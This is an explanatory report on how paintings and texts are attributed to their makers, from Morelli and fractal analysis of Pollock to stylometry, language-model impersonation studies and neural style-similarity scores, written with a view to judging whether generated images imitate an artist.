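Specialists at the Van Gogh Museum considered provenance, style and materials when they rejected *Interior of a Restaurant*, which some experts had taken for Van Gogh's second version of a scene he painted in 1887. Rehs Galleries (2024) reported that no document mentioned the picture before the 1950s. Its brushstrokes and colours did not match his work from his two years in Paris, and chemical tests also provided evidence against the attribution.

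### Morelli's method

Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891), an Italian art critic who had studied medicine and taught anatomy, attributed paintings by comparing minor details such as ears and hands. Painters take care over the composition and the main face, and pupils and forgers study those parts most closely. Painters give less thought to ears and draw them by a habitual formula, while imitators, who also pay ears less attention, draw them by different habits of their own.

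Morelli relied on the features that people notice least, whereas most viewers recognise a style by its most conspicuous ones. His method can fail because a pupil may pick up the master's way of drawing an ear, and a forger can learn any detail that a connoisseur has published.

### Bruegel's drawings

Lyu and colleagues looked for similar habits in the strokes of drawings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder, the sixteenth-century Flemish artist. His landscapes attracted many imitators, and experts have since reassigned some drawings once attributed to him. Farid explained in *Detecting True Art*, from Science News Explores, that a master's strokes might be smooth and consistent where an imitator's are jerky.

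The researchers scanned slides of eight authentic drawings and five imitations from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They removed the colour to make the analysis depend more on strokes, and divided the centre of each image into 64 squares. They then applied a wavelet transform to each square to separate it into coarse and fine detail and into vertical, horizontal and diagonal patterns.

They then summarised the detail in each square at three levels and in three directions. For each of these nine combinations, they calculated the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the strength of the detail. They also predicted the strength at each point from neighbouring points and calculated the same four statistics for the errors. This gave 9 × 8 = 72 numbers per square, so each drawing became a set of 64 points in a 72-dimensional space.

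The researchers compared two drawings by measuring the distance from each point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other, then taking the largest of these distances. They used the resulting distances between drawings to place all 13 in a three-dimensional plot. The authentic drawings lay between 0.17 and 0.90 from their common centre, and the imitations between 1.33 and 2.20. One imitation has the same title as an authentic drawing, *Mule Caravan on Hillside*, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

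The clean separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers placed the centre using drawings they already knew to be Bruegel's and held none back to test whether another authentic drawing would also land close to it. They applied the same method to the six faces in a *Madonna with Child* attributed to Perugino, whose workshop probably painted part of it. Three faces grouped together, while the other three lay apart from them and from each other. This suggested at least four painters, a view some art historians share.

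### Van Gogh's brushwork

The Van Gogh Museum and the Kröller-Müller Museum gave several universities 101 high-resolution greyscale scans of paintings (Johnson, Hendriks and colleagues, 2008, *Image Processing for Artist Identification*). Most of the paintings were by Van Gogh, six were by others, and 13 had a less certain attribution. Three teams developed ways of analysing the brushwork. The Penn State team modelled texture and the geometry of the strokes, and the Maastricht team found that fine texture was stronger in paintings by other artists than in Van Gogh's.

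Polatkan, Jafarpour and colleagues summarise two analyses by the Princeton team in *Detection of Forgery in Paintings Using Supervised Learning*. One used wavelets to separate Van Gogh's style from that of other painters. It was right in most cases, and the paintings it got wrong were either atypical Van Goghs or other painters' work in his style. The other measured very fine detail, on the theory that copyists paint hesitantly and so leave more of it.

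A television programme then tested the teams. Charlotte Caspers, who was training as an art conservator, copied a Van Gogh, and all three teams correctly identified her copy among six images.

The Princeton team's success began to look doubtful when the museums supplied more scans. The new images formed a group of their own because a newer scanner had made them sharper. Polatkan and colleagues then measured blur too slight for the eye to see, and found that the copies were among the sharpest images in the earlier sets. On their index, where a higher number means more blur, the copy in the television test scored 0.097 and the five originals between 0.65 and 0.99, so the teams may have picked out the copy because its image was the sharpest.

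For a fairer test, Caspers painted seven small still lifes and then copied each one as exactly as she could, with the same materials. Each original took about 20 minutes and each copy about two hours. All the pictures were scanned in the same way, and neither Princeton's measure of fine detail nor Maastricht's measure of texture consistently distinguished copies from originals.

Polatkan and colleagues then trained a new classifier on six pairs and tested it on patches from the seventh, repeating this for each pair. It labelled 48% to 67% of the patches correctly, when guessing would get about half right. Training on other patches from the same pair raised this to 72% to 78% for three pairs, but for another pair the classifier labelled every patch of the copy as original. Caspers painted both versions, so the experiment tested whether software can detect copying, not whether it can tell two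 painters apart.

Liu, Chan and Yao (2014), in *Geometric Tight Frame Based Stylometry for Art Authentication of van Gogh Paintings*, reported 88.61% accuracy on 79 paintings, the highest published until then. But 64 of the paintings were by Van Gogh, so a program that always answered "Van Gogh" would have been right 81% of the time, which is within their 95% confidence interval of 78% to 95%. Uneven sharpness may have raised their accuracy too, because their images came from the Maastricht team.

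### Pollock and fractals

Pollock poured and dripped paint onto canvas laid on the floor, so his abstract pictures have few ordinary brushstrokes to examine and no painted details such as ears. In 1999 the physicist Richard Taylor and his colleagues proposed that the patterns were fractals, which have similar structure at every scale.

To test whether a painted pattern is a fractal, a researcher lays a grid of squares over the picture and counts how many contain paint, then repeats the count with smaller squares. If the pattern is a fractal, the number of filled squares N follows N ∝ L^(−D), where L is the side length of the squares and D is the fractal dimension. Each halving of L doubles the count for a line (D = 1), quadruples it for a solid area (D = 2), and multiplies it by about 2.8 for a pattern with D = 1.5.

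Taylor's group found two dimensions in Pollock's work. They attributed the one at small scales to dripping paint and the one at larger scales to the movement of his body. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2007), in *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis*, list the criteria the group drew from this. The dimension must be lower for small squares than for large ones, the change must occur at a square size above 1 cm, and the counts must fit the formula closely. In a painting with several colours, each colour layer and the painting as a whole must meet these criteria separately.

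After a group of possible Pollocks known as the Matter paintings was discovered, Taylor used the method to analyse six of them and found that none met the criteria. Pigment analysis later showed that some of the paints dated from after Pollock's death.

Katherine Jones-Smith and Harsh Mathur, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, challenged the method in 2006. In *Revisiting Pollock's Drip Paintings*, they argued that the range of scales in a painting is too narrow to establish that it is fractal, and that Taylor's group had based its limits on only 17 of about 180 drip paintings. They also made *Untitled 5*, a quick freehand Photoshop drawing that met every criterion the group had published.

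Their 2007 study with Lawrence Krauss tested paintings instead of drawings. Two local artists imitated Pollock's technique for the study, and both of the imitations analysed met the criteria. Of three undisputed Pollocks, two failed and the third passed only under a looser version of the criteria. One of two Matter paintings also passed under the looser version. The criteria therefore accepted works that Pollock did not paint and rejected works that he did.

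Taylor's side replied in a comment by Micolich, Scannell and colleagues (2007). They wrote that they had always meant fractal analysis to be used alongside provenance, materials and connoisseurship. They also noted that their critics had reported dimensions above 2, which are impossible for a flat image and suggested a counting error. That objection casts some doubt on the results for the painted works, but it does not affect *Untitled 5*, whose dimensions were 1.53 and 1.84. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2008) replied that the measurements were useless even as a supplement.

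Taylor has since worked with Smith and other colleagues to train a neural network on square sections cut from 588 works, 189 of them poured paintings by Pollock. The network gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers count 0.56 or more as a close match to Pollock. They report an accuracy of 98.9%, but this is probably optimistic, because they chose both the threshold and one of the test sets to give the best result. Two works by others still scored 0.56 or more, one by the French artist Henri Michaux and one made with a swinging paint container that the researchers call the Pollockizer.

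Fractal measures have also returned in a 2026 study of Van Gogh, announced by IOP Publishing, that converts high-resolution images of paintings into relief-like maps and measures surface roughness. Because the maps come from photographs, the method would need the same check on image quality that undid the earlier work.

### The de Brécy Tondo

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of a Madonna and child. Its Madonna closely resembles the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, an altarpiece of about 1513. The collector who owned the tondo believed Raphael had painted both works, but most experts thought the tondo was probably a Victorian copy, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

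In January 2023 researchers at the universities of Nottingham and Bradford announced that facial recognition software had rated the two Madonnas 97% similar. They concluded that the same artist had painted both, and a gallery in Bradford put the Tondo on display that summer. Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford then built a second system that analysed the whole picture, including brushstrokes, and its results also pointed to Raphael. Bradford Council quoted his conclusion that the two works were "undoubtedly by the same artist".

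Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells software-based authentication, tested the painting with its own system and got an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint it.

The face result is the easiest to explain because developers train facial recognition to find the same person in different photographs. It therefore gives high scores to two pictures of the same face, whoever made them. Rehs Galleries (2023) objected that a copy is supposed to look like the original. In this report's terms, the software measured content, so a faithful copy of the *Sistine Madonna* would also score high.

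Ugail's second system was closer to Art Recognition's, and the company attributes the remaining disagreement to the training examples. According to Art Recognition's *Raphael*, the Bradford group used 49 images and the company more than 100. The company also says that Bradford's examples of work by others included no imitation Madonnas, while its own did. A system trained without good imitations can learn to distinguish Raphael's general look from other styles without learning to distinguish his work from a copyist's. This explanation comes from one side of the dispute, but it is plausible, and the company has published its Raphael training set so that others can check it.

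Physical evidence has not settled who painted the Tondo. Italy Magazine reported that an earlier pigment study dated it to the sixteenth or seventeenth century, which counts against the theory that it is Victorian. But Raphael died in 1520, and painters in both centuries often copied famous works. The Critic faulted the software for ignoring this practice.

The 97% measures how similar two faces are, and the 85% depends on which pictures the company chose for training, so an owner cannot learn from either how often the system is wrong. Harris (2023) reported in *A question of attribution* that connoisseurs and the makers of such software agreed it can supplement expert judgement but does not replace it.

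### Why a picture can fail attribution and still imitate a style

People who attribute paintings look for details that an imitator overlooks, because any competent imitator will copy the conspicuous ones. An imitation succeeds if viewers see the features they associate with the artist, even if the ears or the finest strokes are wrong. In Lyu's test, all five Bruegel imitations lay well outside the group of authentic drawings, although some had once passed as Bruegel's own work and so clearly carried his style.

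Of the three traditional kinds of evidence, only visual comparison still applies directly to a generated picture. A digital file has no pigments to test, and it comes from a model and its training data rather than a chain of owners. Everybody already knows that the artist did not paint the picture, so the comparison has to determine whether it imitates the artist's style.

Smith and colleagues tested their Pollock network on 87 machine-made pictures, some of them generated by OpenAI's DALL-E from the prompts "jackson pollock" and "jackson pollock imitation". The network rejected all 87. This shows that the network could tell these pictures from Pollock's paintings, but it does not prove that image generators cannot imitate him. The researchers did not ask viewers whether the pictures looked like Pollocks. Resolution may also have affected the result, since the network's scores for real Pollocks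 fall when an image is too coarse.

A high score can also mislead. The same network gave a photograph of a thicket a score of 0.71, above its threshold for a Pollock, and accepted a test pattern of slightly tilted black and white bars, though neither image imitates Pollock in any ordinary sense.

The Princeton team's analysis of Van Gogh's style came closer to what someone complaining about a generator needs. It sometimes grouped other painters' pictures in his style with his own, which is a serious fault in an attribution test but roughly what a measure of style imitation should do. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics*, a review of the field, similarly distinguishes identifying an artist among many others from detecting forgeries, and warns that a method good at one may be poor at the other. Most neural style scores belong with the first task.

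Morelli's reasoning applies only partly to generators. A human imitator gets details such as ears wrong through inattention, but training fits a diffusion model to whole pictures, so the model may pick up a painter's minor habits along with the obvious ones. If its output shared details that few people notice, they would help an artist prove copying, because a shared genre would be less likely to explain them. They would do little for a trade dress claim, which depends on what buyers recognise.

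Studies of generated images can easily repeat these mistakes. Scans of paintings and generated files usually differ in sharpness and compression, so a classifier can separate them without learning anything about style, as may have happened with the Van Gogh copies. Researchers can reduce this risk by converting all images to the same resolution and format. The comparison set also needs to include work by the artist's closest rivals, which for Greg Rutkowski means other painters of fantasy landscapes.

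## How texts are attributed to an author

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and scholars use it mainly to work out who wrote a disputed text. Stylometrists count function words such as "of", "by" and "upon" because writers need them whatever their subject and choose them without much thought. Morelli compared ears for a similar reason, since painters draw them by habit.

### The Federalist Papers

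Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers* anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the essays. Their prose is hard to tell apart. In the undisputed essays, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted words to judge whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. They avoided words such as "war", because how often either man used them depended on his topic. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

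To combine the evidence from many words, Mosteller and Wallace used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a word's count is if Madison wrote the essay than if Hamilton did. In their illustration, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. The probability that "also" appears exactly four times in a 2,000-word essay is then 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did, a ratio of about 10 to 1 for Madison. Someone who had thought the odds were 999 to 1 for Hamilton should now put them at about 100 to 1. If the words occur independently, the ratios for separate words can be multiplied.

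In their main analysis, Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words and found that Madison had probably written all 12 essays. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, with odds of about 80 to 1 in his favor. They warned against taking their largest odds literally. Using a different formula for how word counts vary changed the odds for one essay by a factor of 22,000, and no formula accounted for a calculation error or for one man heavily revising the other's draft.

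In a simpler analysis, they also chose words and weights using about half of the essays of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The Bruegel study did not do this. The gap between the two men's average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations on the first half to 4.5 on the second. "Upon" worked as well as before, but words with more specific meanings, such as "destruction" and "vigor", lost most of their value.

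### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed Delta, a simpler measure that can compare a text with any number of candidates. A researcher takes the most frequent words in a collection, usually between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). For each word, the researcher subtracts its average frequency in the collection from its frequency in the text and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting z-score is 0 if the text uses the word at the average rate and 1 if it uses the word one standard deviation more. Without this step, very common words such as "the" would outweigh the others.

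Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of a candidate's writing A, over m words:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

Suppose the disputed text has z-scores of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2 for three words. Author A's z-scores are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and Delta, their mean, is 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.17. Author B's z-scores are −0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, so the gaps are 1.1, 1.4 and 0.8, and Delta is 3.3 / 3 = 1.1, which means the text is much closer to A.

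Researchers have since proposed many variants of Delta. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) tests two new ones on English, German, French and Russian literature, and one of them consistently matched or beat the original. The paper also splits each distance into the contributions of individual words, so a reader can check whether a result depends on a few odd words. The embeddings that most image researchers use don't allow this.

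### Choosing among candidates and verifying one

Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. The study of Luke converts the distances into probabilities by calculating e^(−cΔ) for each candidate, where c is a constant, and dividing by the total for all candidates. With c = 1, the example above gives author A a probability of 72%. A text very unlike both authors, at a distance of 3.0 from A and 4.0 from B, would still give A 73%.

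Attributing a text to the most similar candidate is reasonable for a closed set, in which the true author must be one of the people compared. Historians had narrowed the disputed *Federalist* essays to two men, although even there Mosteller and Wallace suspected that Madison had borrowed much of one jointly written essay, No. 20, from another writer. In an open set, the author may be somebody else, and the researcher has to decide whether one particular person wrote the text, a task stylometrists call verification. A complaint that a generator imitates an artist is closer to verification, because a picture can be more like Greg Rutkowski's work than Monet's without being much like either.

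Verification needs a standard for how close is close enough. Koppel and Winter (2014), in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, proposed getting one from decoys. Their impostors method works as follows:

1. Take the disputed text and a text that the candidate certainly wrote.
2. Collect impostors, which are comparable texts by other people. Nobody who might have written either of the two texts can be among them.
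3. Choose some of the words or other features at random, and use only these to measure how similar the disputed text is to the candidate's text and to each impostor.
4. Count a win if the candidate's text is closer than every impostor.
5. Repeat with other random choices and calculate the share of wins. *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method* uses 100 different sets of features.

As Computational Stylistics' *Authorship verification with the package 'stylo'* explains, the aim is to test whether two texts are significantly more similar to each other than to the decoys. A candidate who wins 95 rounds out of 100 resembles the disputed text in many ways, while one who wins 20 may share only a few habits with its author.

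*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses the method to test an old suspicion that her husband Percy wrote the novel. It sets two thresholds and treats any result between them as inconclusive. Every run favoured Mary Shelley, with little sign of Percy. Because the method may favour authors with more works in the collection, the researchers also ran it on eleven works known to be by one or the other.

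The impostors method can work on texts of only 500 words, and a version of it beat all the other entries in a 2013 verification contest. But *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) points out that it is slow, gives slightly different results each time and is often hard to interpret. It also depends heavily on the choice of impostors, the texts by other people used for comparison. When researchers used business emails or academic articles as impostors for texts of another kind, performance fell to 0.54, close to guessing. Two blog posts by different people resemble each other more than either resembles a business email, so with emails as impostors the method would accept almost any blogger as the author.

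### People who imitate other writers

Writers can mislead these methods on purpose. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2006 experiment in which Kacmarcik and Gamon changed 14 words per thousand in the *Federalist Papers*. These changes altered the result of a standard method that otherwise identified the right author.

Brennan and Greenstadt asked people to disguise their own writing and, separately, to imitate another writer. According to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), the success rates of all the attribution methods they tried dropped sharply, and only one method stayed above chance. The methods also tended to attribute the imitations to the writers being imitated. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) cites an extended study with 45 writers, in which precision (the share of attributions that are correct) fell below 5%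 when imitations were included.

This result is close to total failure for a court that wants to know who wrote a letter, but it is more encouraging for measuring imitation, because the software responded to the style the participants were aiming at. The Princeton analysis did the same with pictures that other painters made in Van Gogh's manner.

Closer reading can still expose an imitator. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists found that he put them in different grammatical positions than she had, which a simple count of semicolons would have missed.

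### Language models as imitators

Zeng and Nini (2026) recount the Starbuck case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* and test whether a language model could impersonate someone more successfully. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They tested the output with six verification methods, including a version of the impostors method, and expressed each result as a likelihood ratio. Most of the ratios favoured a different author, and elaborate prompts were no more reliable than a one-sentence instruction.

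Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that the imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the writing of the people imitated, who tend to repeat favourite phrases. They suspect that two of the neural networks were partly detecting machine-written text. If so, a rejection may mean only that a machine wrote the text, and it gives little information about how well the text captures the person's style. The Pollock network's rejection of all 87 machine-made pictures is ambiguous in the same way.

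In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers they chose the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style, which probably made the task easier. Each model received three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. With two sets of sample reviews and two prompts per person, the six models wrote 2,400 texts.

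One study measured likeness with LUAR, a network trained to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. On genuine reviews its AUC was 0.96, meaning that a random pair of reviews by one person was closer than a random pair by two people 96% of the time. The average cosine distance was 0.197 for pairs by one person and 0.371 for pairs by different people. The study counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the author's samples was below 0.2648, the value that best separated the two kinds of pair.

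Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. However, Gemini copied much of its text from the samples, so much of its success was replication. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, compared with 58 such matches between the reviewers' own two sets of reviews. Gemini still produced 690 matches with the other prompt, which strongly discouraged copying.

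For five of the six models, imitations were closer when the person's reviews were more consistent. How much the person differed from other reviewers made no reliable difference. If the same holds outside product reviews, an artist with a highly distinctive style may be no easier to imitate than one with an ordinary but consistent style.

Imitating famous writers is a different test, because their work was probably in the model's training data. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompt gave only a name and a topic. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician. A classifier with only eight features distinguished the imitations from the originals about as well as a large neural network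 did.

The most useful feature was perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the next word poorly. Obama's tweets had a median of 63.8, while the imitations had medians between 17.9 and 27.6. Claude's Whitman poems scored 83.5, close to the originals' 82.1. The classifier only had to tell human from machine, so its success does not show whether the imitations of Whitman resembled him more than they resembled other poets. The imitations in this study had a less varied vocabulary than the originals, the reverse of what Zeng and Nini found, so the signs of machine writing depend on the task.

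In *Beyond the surface*, Mikros (2025) had GPT-4o write on themes shared by Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley in three ways: with no instruction to imitate (the control), with the author's name, and with samples of the author's work. The samples brought the text closer to the author's style, but it still overlapped considerably with GPT-4o's ordinary prose.

Fine-tuning a model on an author's books can reverse readers' judgement of how faithfully it imitates the author's style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that trained creative writers and three AI systems wrote in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers did not know who or what had written each passage. Among 28 readers with graduate training in writing, the odds ratio for stylistic faithfulness was 0.16 for prompted AI,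 where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human writers. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the ratio rose to 8.16, favouring the AI. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author. The readers compared the AI's writing with that of human imitators, not with new work by the author, so an authorship verifier might still distinguish it from the author's own prose. Even so, failed attempts with prompts are poor evidence that a model can't learn a style.

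Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, fine-tuned models on nineteenth-century novelists such as Dickens and Austen. They judged the output with a detector trained on the novelists' sentences and found that it reflected the novelists' patterns. But a closed-set detector, which chooses only among known novelists, can credit a sentence to Dickens because it is more like Dickens than Austen, even if it isn't much like either.

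### What carries over to pictures and sound

Researchers can use comparison groups for pictures and recordings much as stylometrists do for texts. The failure with business emails is another reason to choose decoy artists from the same genre as the artist being tested.

Evaluators can also measure errors on authentic works before judging imitations. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well language models imitate everyday writers, first tested its measures on people's own texts. One measure matched a text to the right author in 69.1% to 81.9% of cases, so even a perfect imitation would often fail that test.

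Word counts have no direct equivalent for pictures. A text comes already divided into words, so two researchers who count "upon" will get the same number. A picture has no agreed list of parts, so software has to find the brushstrokes first. Text researchers can also remove much of the content, as Zeng and Nini did for some of their methods by replacing nouns, verbs and other topical words with labels for their grammatical type. A painting's subject can't be removed without changing the brushwork, so image researchers have to compare pictures of similar subjects instead. Music lies in between, because the notes in a score can be counted but a singer's tone cannot.

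Another approach doesn't require choosing a list of features. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model from scratch on the work of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. They also used the approach to confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name. A similar approach might work on the sequences of codes that some music generators use to represent sound, but the researchers tested theirs only on books.

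## How software scores the style of an image

Most image researchers use a neural network to extract features, because images have no words like "upon" to count. The scoring methods differ mainly in what the network was originally trained to do.

### Gram matrices

Gram matrices come from neural style transfer, in which software repaints a photograph in the style of a chosen painting. Somepalli and colleagues credit Leon Gatys and his co-authors with introducing Gram matrices as a description of style. Researchers usually compute them with VGG, a network trained to recognise objects.

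Each layer of such a network has many channels. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a patch of blue, and produces a number for each position in the picture. The Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels, which measures how strongly the two respond in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ × Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel responds to short dabs of paint and another to blue, in a picture with only four positions. If the responses to dabs are 2, 0, 1 and 0, and those to blue are 1, 0, 3 and 0, the entry for this pair is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 5. Shuffling the four positions reorders the products without changing their sum. If the blue moves to the positions without dabs, its responses become 0, 1, 0 and 3, and the entry falls to 0.

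The matrix is a sum over all positions, so it records that a picture has blue dabs but not where they are. It still captures texture because each response covers a small patch, including how strokes and colours meet inside it. Ignoring layout helps when comparing a harbour with a portrait by the same painter, but it also loses composition, which Somepalli and colleagues count as part of style. Deeper layers cover larger patches, so they keep a little more of the arrangement.

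Researchers compare two pictures by calculating the mean squared difference between their Gram matrices. *StyleJudge* (2026), a study of automatic graders for style transfer, uses this method. A result of 0 means the matrices are the same. When Somepalli and colleagues used Gram matrices to search WikiArt, the nearest match was by the same artist in 25.9% of cases. They took the matrix from a single layer, while style transfer usually combines several, so using more layers might work better.

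### General-purpose embeddings

How well a network captures style depends on its training. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, which often mention an artist, a medium or a movement. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned from images alone, with altered copies much like those used to train copy detectors, so it tends to ignore style.

Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2 on WikiArt in *StyleDecoupler*. The first match was correct for 58.4% of queries with CLIP and 40.0% with DINOv2. DINOv2 also did worse in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026), which examined which artists each score could single out. It failed on 40 artists, while CLIP, CSD and SigLIP, another network trained on captions, each failed on 12 to 14.

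CLIP learns from image captions, which mostly describe the subject, so it responds mainly to what an image shows. Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images of dogs in the styles of various artists, then searched with CLIP for the most similar real pictures. CLIP tended to return other pictures of dogs.

### Contrastive Style Descriptors

Somepalli and colleagues built CSD to correct this. They started with 12 million captioned web images that had high automatic ratings for attractiveness, and searched the captions for about 5,600 names of artists, media and movements. They dropped any term with more than 100,000 hits, because such terms were usually words like "picture" that indicate no particular style. About a million images and 3,840 tags remained. Many images were duplicates, so they used the copy detector SSCD to find near-identical ones, kept one of each and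 merged their tags. The final collection, LAION-Styles, has 511,921 images.

The training loss pulls together the embeddings of images that share a tag. For an image i and another image j with at least one tag in common, it is in essence

Loss = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other images in the training batch, and τ is a constant of 0.1 that magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose a batch contains one image that shares a tag with i and one that doesn't. If their similarities to i are 0.5 and 0.6, the fraction is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁶) ≈ 0.27 and the loss is about 1.3. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Once the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is only about 0.007.

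Training counts two paintings as a match if their captions share any tag, such as a movement or medium, even if the paintings are by different artists. As a result, the software sometimes learns to treat artists as similar when they would need to be told apart in a dispute.

Somepalli and colleagues added a second loss that needs no tags. It works like the training of copy detectors, but with different alterations. They flipped, rotated and resized the images but did not blur them or change their colours, so the network learned to ignore orientation and size while still using colour and texture.

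The tags and the alterations worked better together than separately. In a smaller version of CSD, the first match on WikiArt was correct in 51.8% of cases with the tags alone, 49.1% with the alterations alone and 56.2% with both. CLIP of the same size, without further training, was correct in 52.2%. CSD begins as a copy of CLIP. When the researchers began with SSCD instead, the figure fell to 33.2%, so much of CSD's accuracy comes from CLIP.

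The larger version of CSD modestly outperformed CLIP of the same size on WikiArt in 2024. Its nearest match was by the right artist in 64.6% of cases, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 25.9% for Gram matrices. At least one of its ten nearest matches was by the right artist in 85.7% of cases, compared with 82.9% for CLIP.

Most of CSD's mistakes were between painters of the same movement. It repeatedly confused the Impressionists Monet, Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who all painted many landscapes, with one another, and did the same with the Cubists Picasso and Georges Braque. These mistakes are especially serious in a dispute about one artist, because CSD has to distinguish that artist from close colleagues.

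The researchers also asked 30 people without art training to pick, from four paintings, the one by the same artist as a fifth. They did worse than every network except SSCD. This supports using CSD to sort paintings by artist, but it also means that a network may find a likeness that ordinary viewers do not see, and most of the legal tests depend on what those viewers see.

Nearest-match accuracy on WikiArt depends only on the order of the similarity scores. A network could rank every painting correctly even if all its scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so this accuracy does not support fixed cut-offs such as those Somepalli and colleagues proposed, 0.5 for the absence of an artist's style and 0.8 for its presence.

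### Combinations of readable tags

A CSD score doesn't identify the features that two pictures share, so an expert could not use it to name them in court. Moayeri and colleagues built ArtSavant to address this. One of its two methods, TagMatch, describes each picture in words and looks for combinations of words that fit only one artist.

They had two language models suggest terms for describing art, then edited the list by hand to 260 concepts under 16 aspects, such as medium, colour, shape and brushwork. They used CLIP to measure how well each concept fits each picture. Concepts about subject matter usually score higher in CLIP than those about brushwork, so a single cut-off would have selected mostly subject-matter concepts. They therefore compared each concept only with others under the same aspect, and assigned it to the picture if its similarity was more than 1.75 standard deviations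 above that aspect's average.

No single tag identifies an artist. About 40% of the 372 artists in the reference collection often used simple colours, but only 15% combined simple colours with an Impressionist style. TagMatch therefore lists every combination of tags in each picture (31 for a picture with five tags) and keeps those that occur in at least three of the artist's works. Longer combinations fit fewer artists, and some fit only one.

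TagMatch identifies whose style a set of pictures carries by comparing the set's tag combinations with those of the reference artists, starting with the rarest. When Moayeri and colleagues tested it on real works they had held back, it ranked the right artist first in 61.6% of cases and in the top ten in 88.4%. Their other method, a classifier built on CLIP embeddings, was more accurate but doesn't show the basis for its answers. With TagMatch, a judge could examine the shared tags and the pictures that carry them, and disagree with the result.

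The judge would sometimes be right to doubt a tag. The researchers asked three online workers whether an assigned tag matched the picture for each of 1,000 images. A majority said no in 17% of cases, and all three agreed in only 51%. People may differ about what counts as "expressive" brushwork, but a combination of four tags is no more reliable than its least reliable tag.

A rare combination can also arise by chance. With 260 concepts there are 33,670 possible pairs and almost 2.9 million possible triples, and each artist in the collection has at least 100 works. Three pictures that happen to share an unusual triple are enough to create an apparent signature. The test on held-back works shows that TagMatch's rankings are often right overall, but it does not show that any particular combination is part of an artist's style. An expert would have to check how often that combination recurs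 in works that weren't used to find it. Some tags describe subject matter, so an expert who wants to isolate style would have to remove them.

### Comparing pairs and comparing sets

TagMatch compares sets of pictures, while most embedding scores compare two pictures at a time. Comparing pairs can mislead when someone searches a large collection for the closest match. In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) took 2,500 pictures from each of two generators and found the closest match to each picture among 2,500 human artworks. They flagged a pair if its two pictures were more alike than 99% of the closest matches among human works in the same style.

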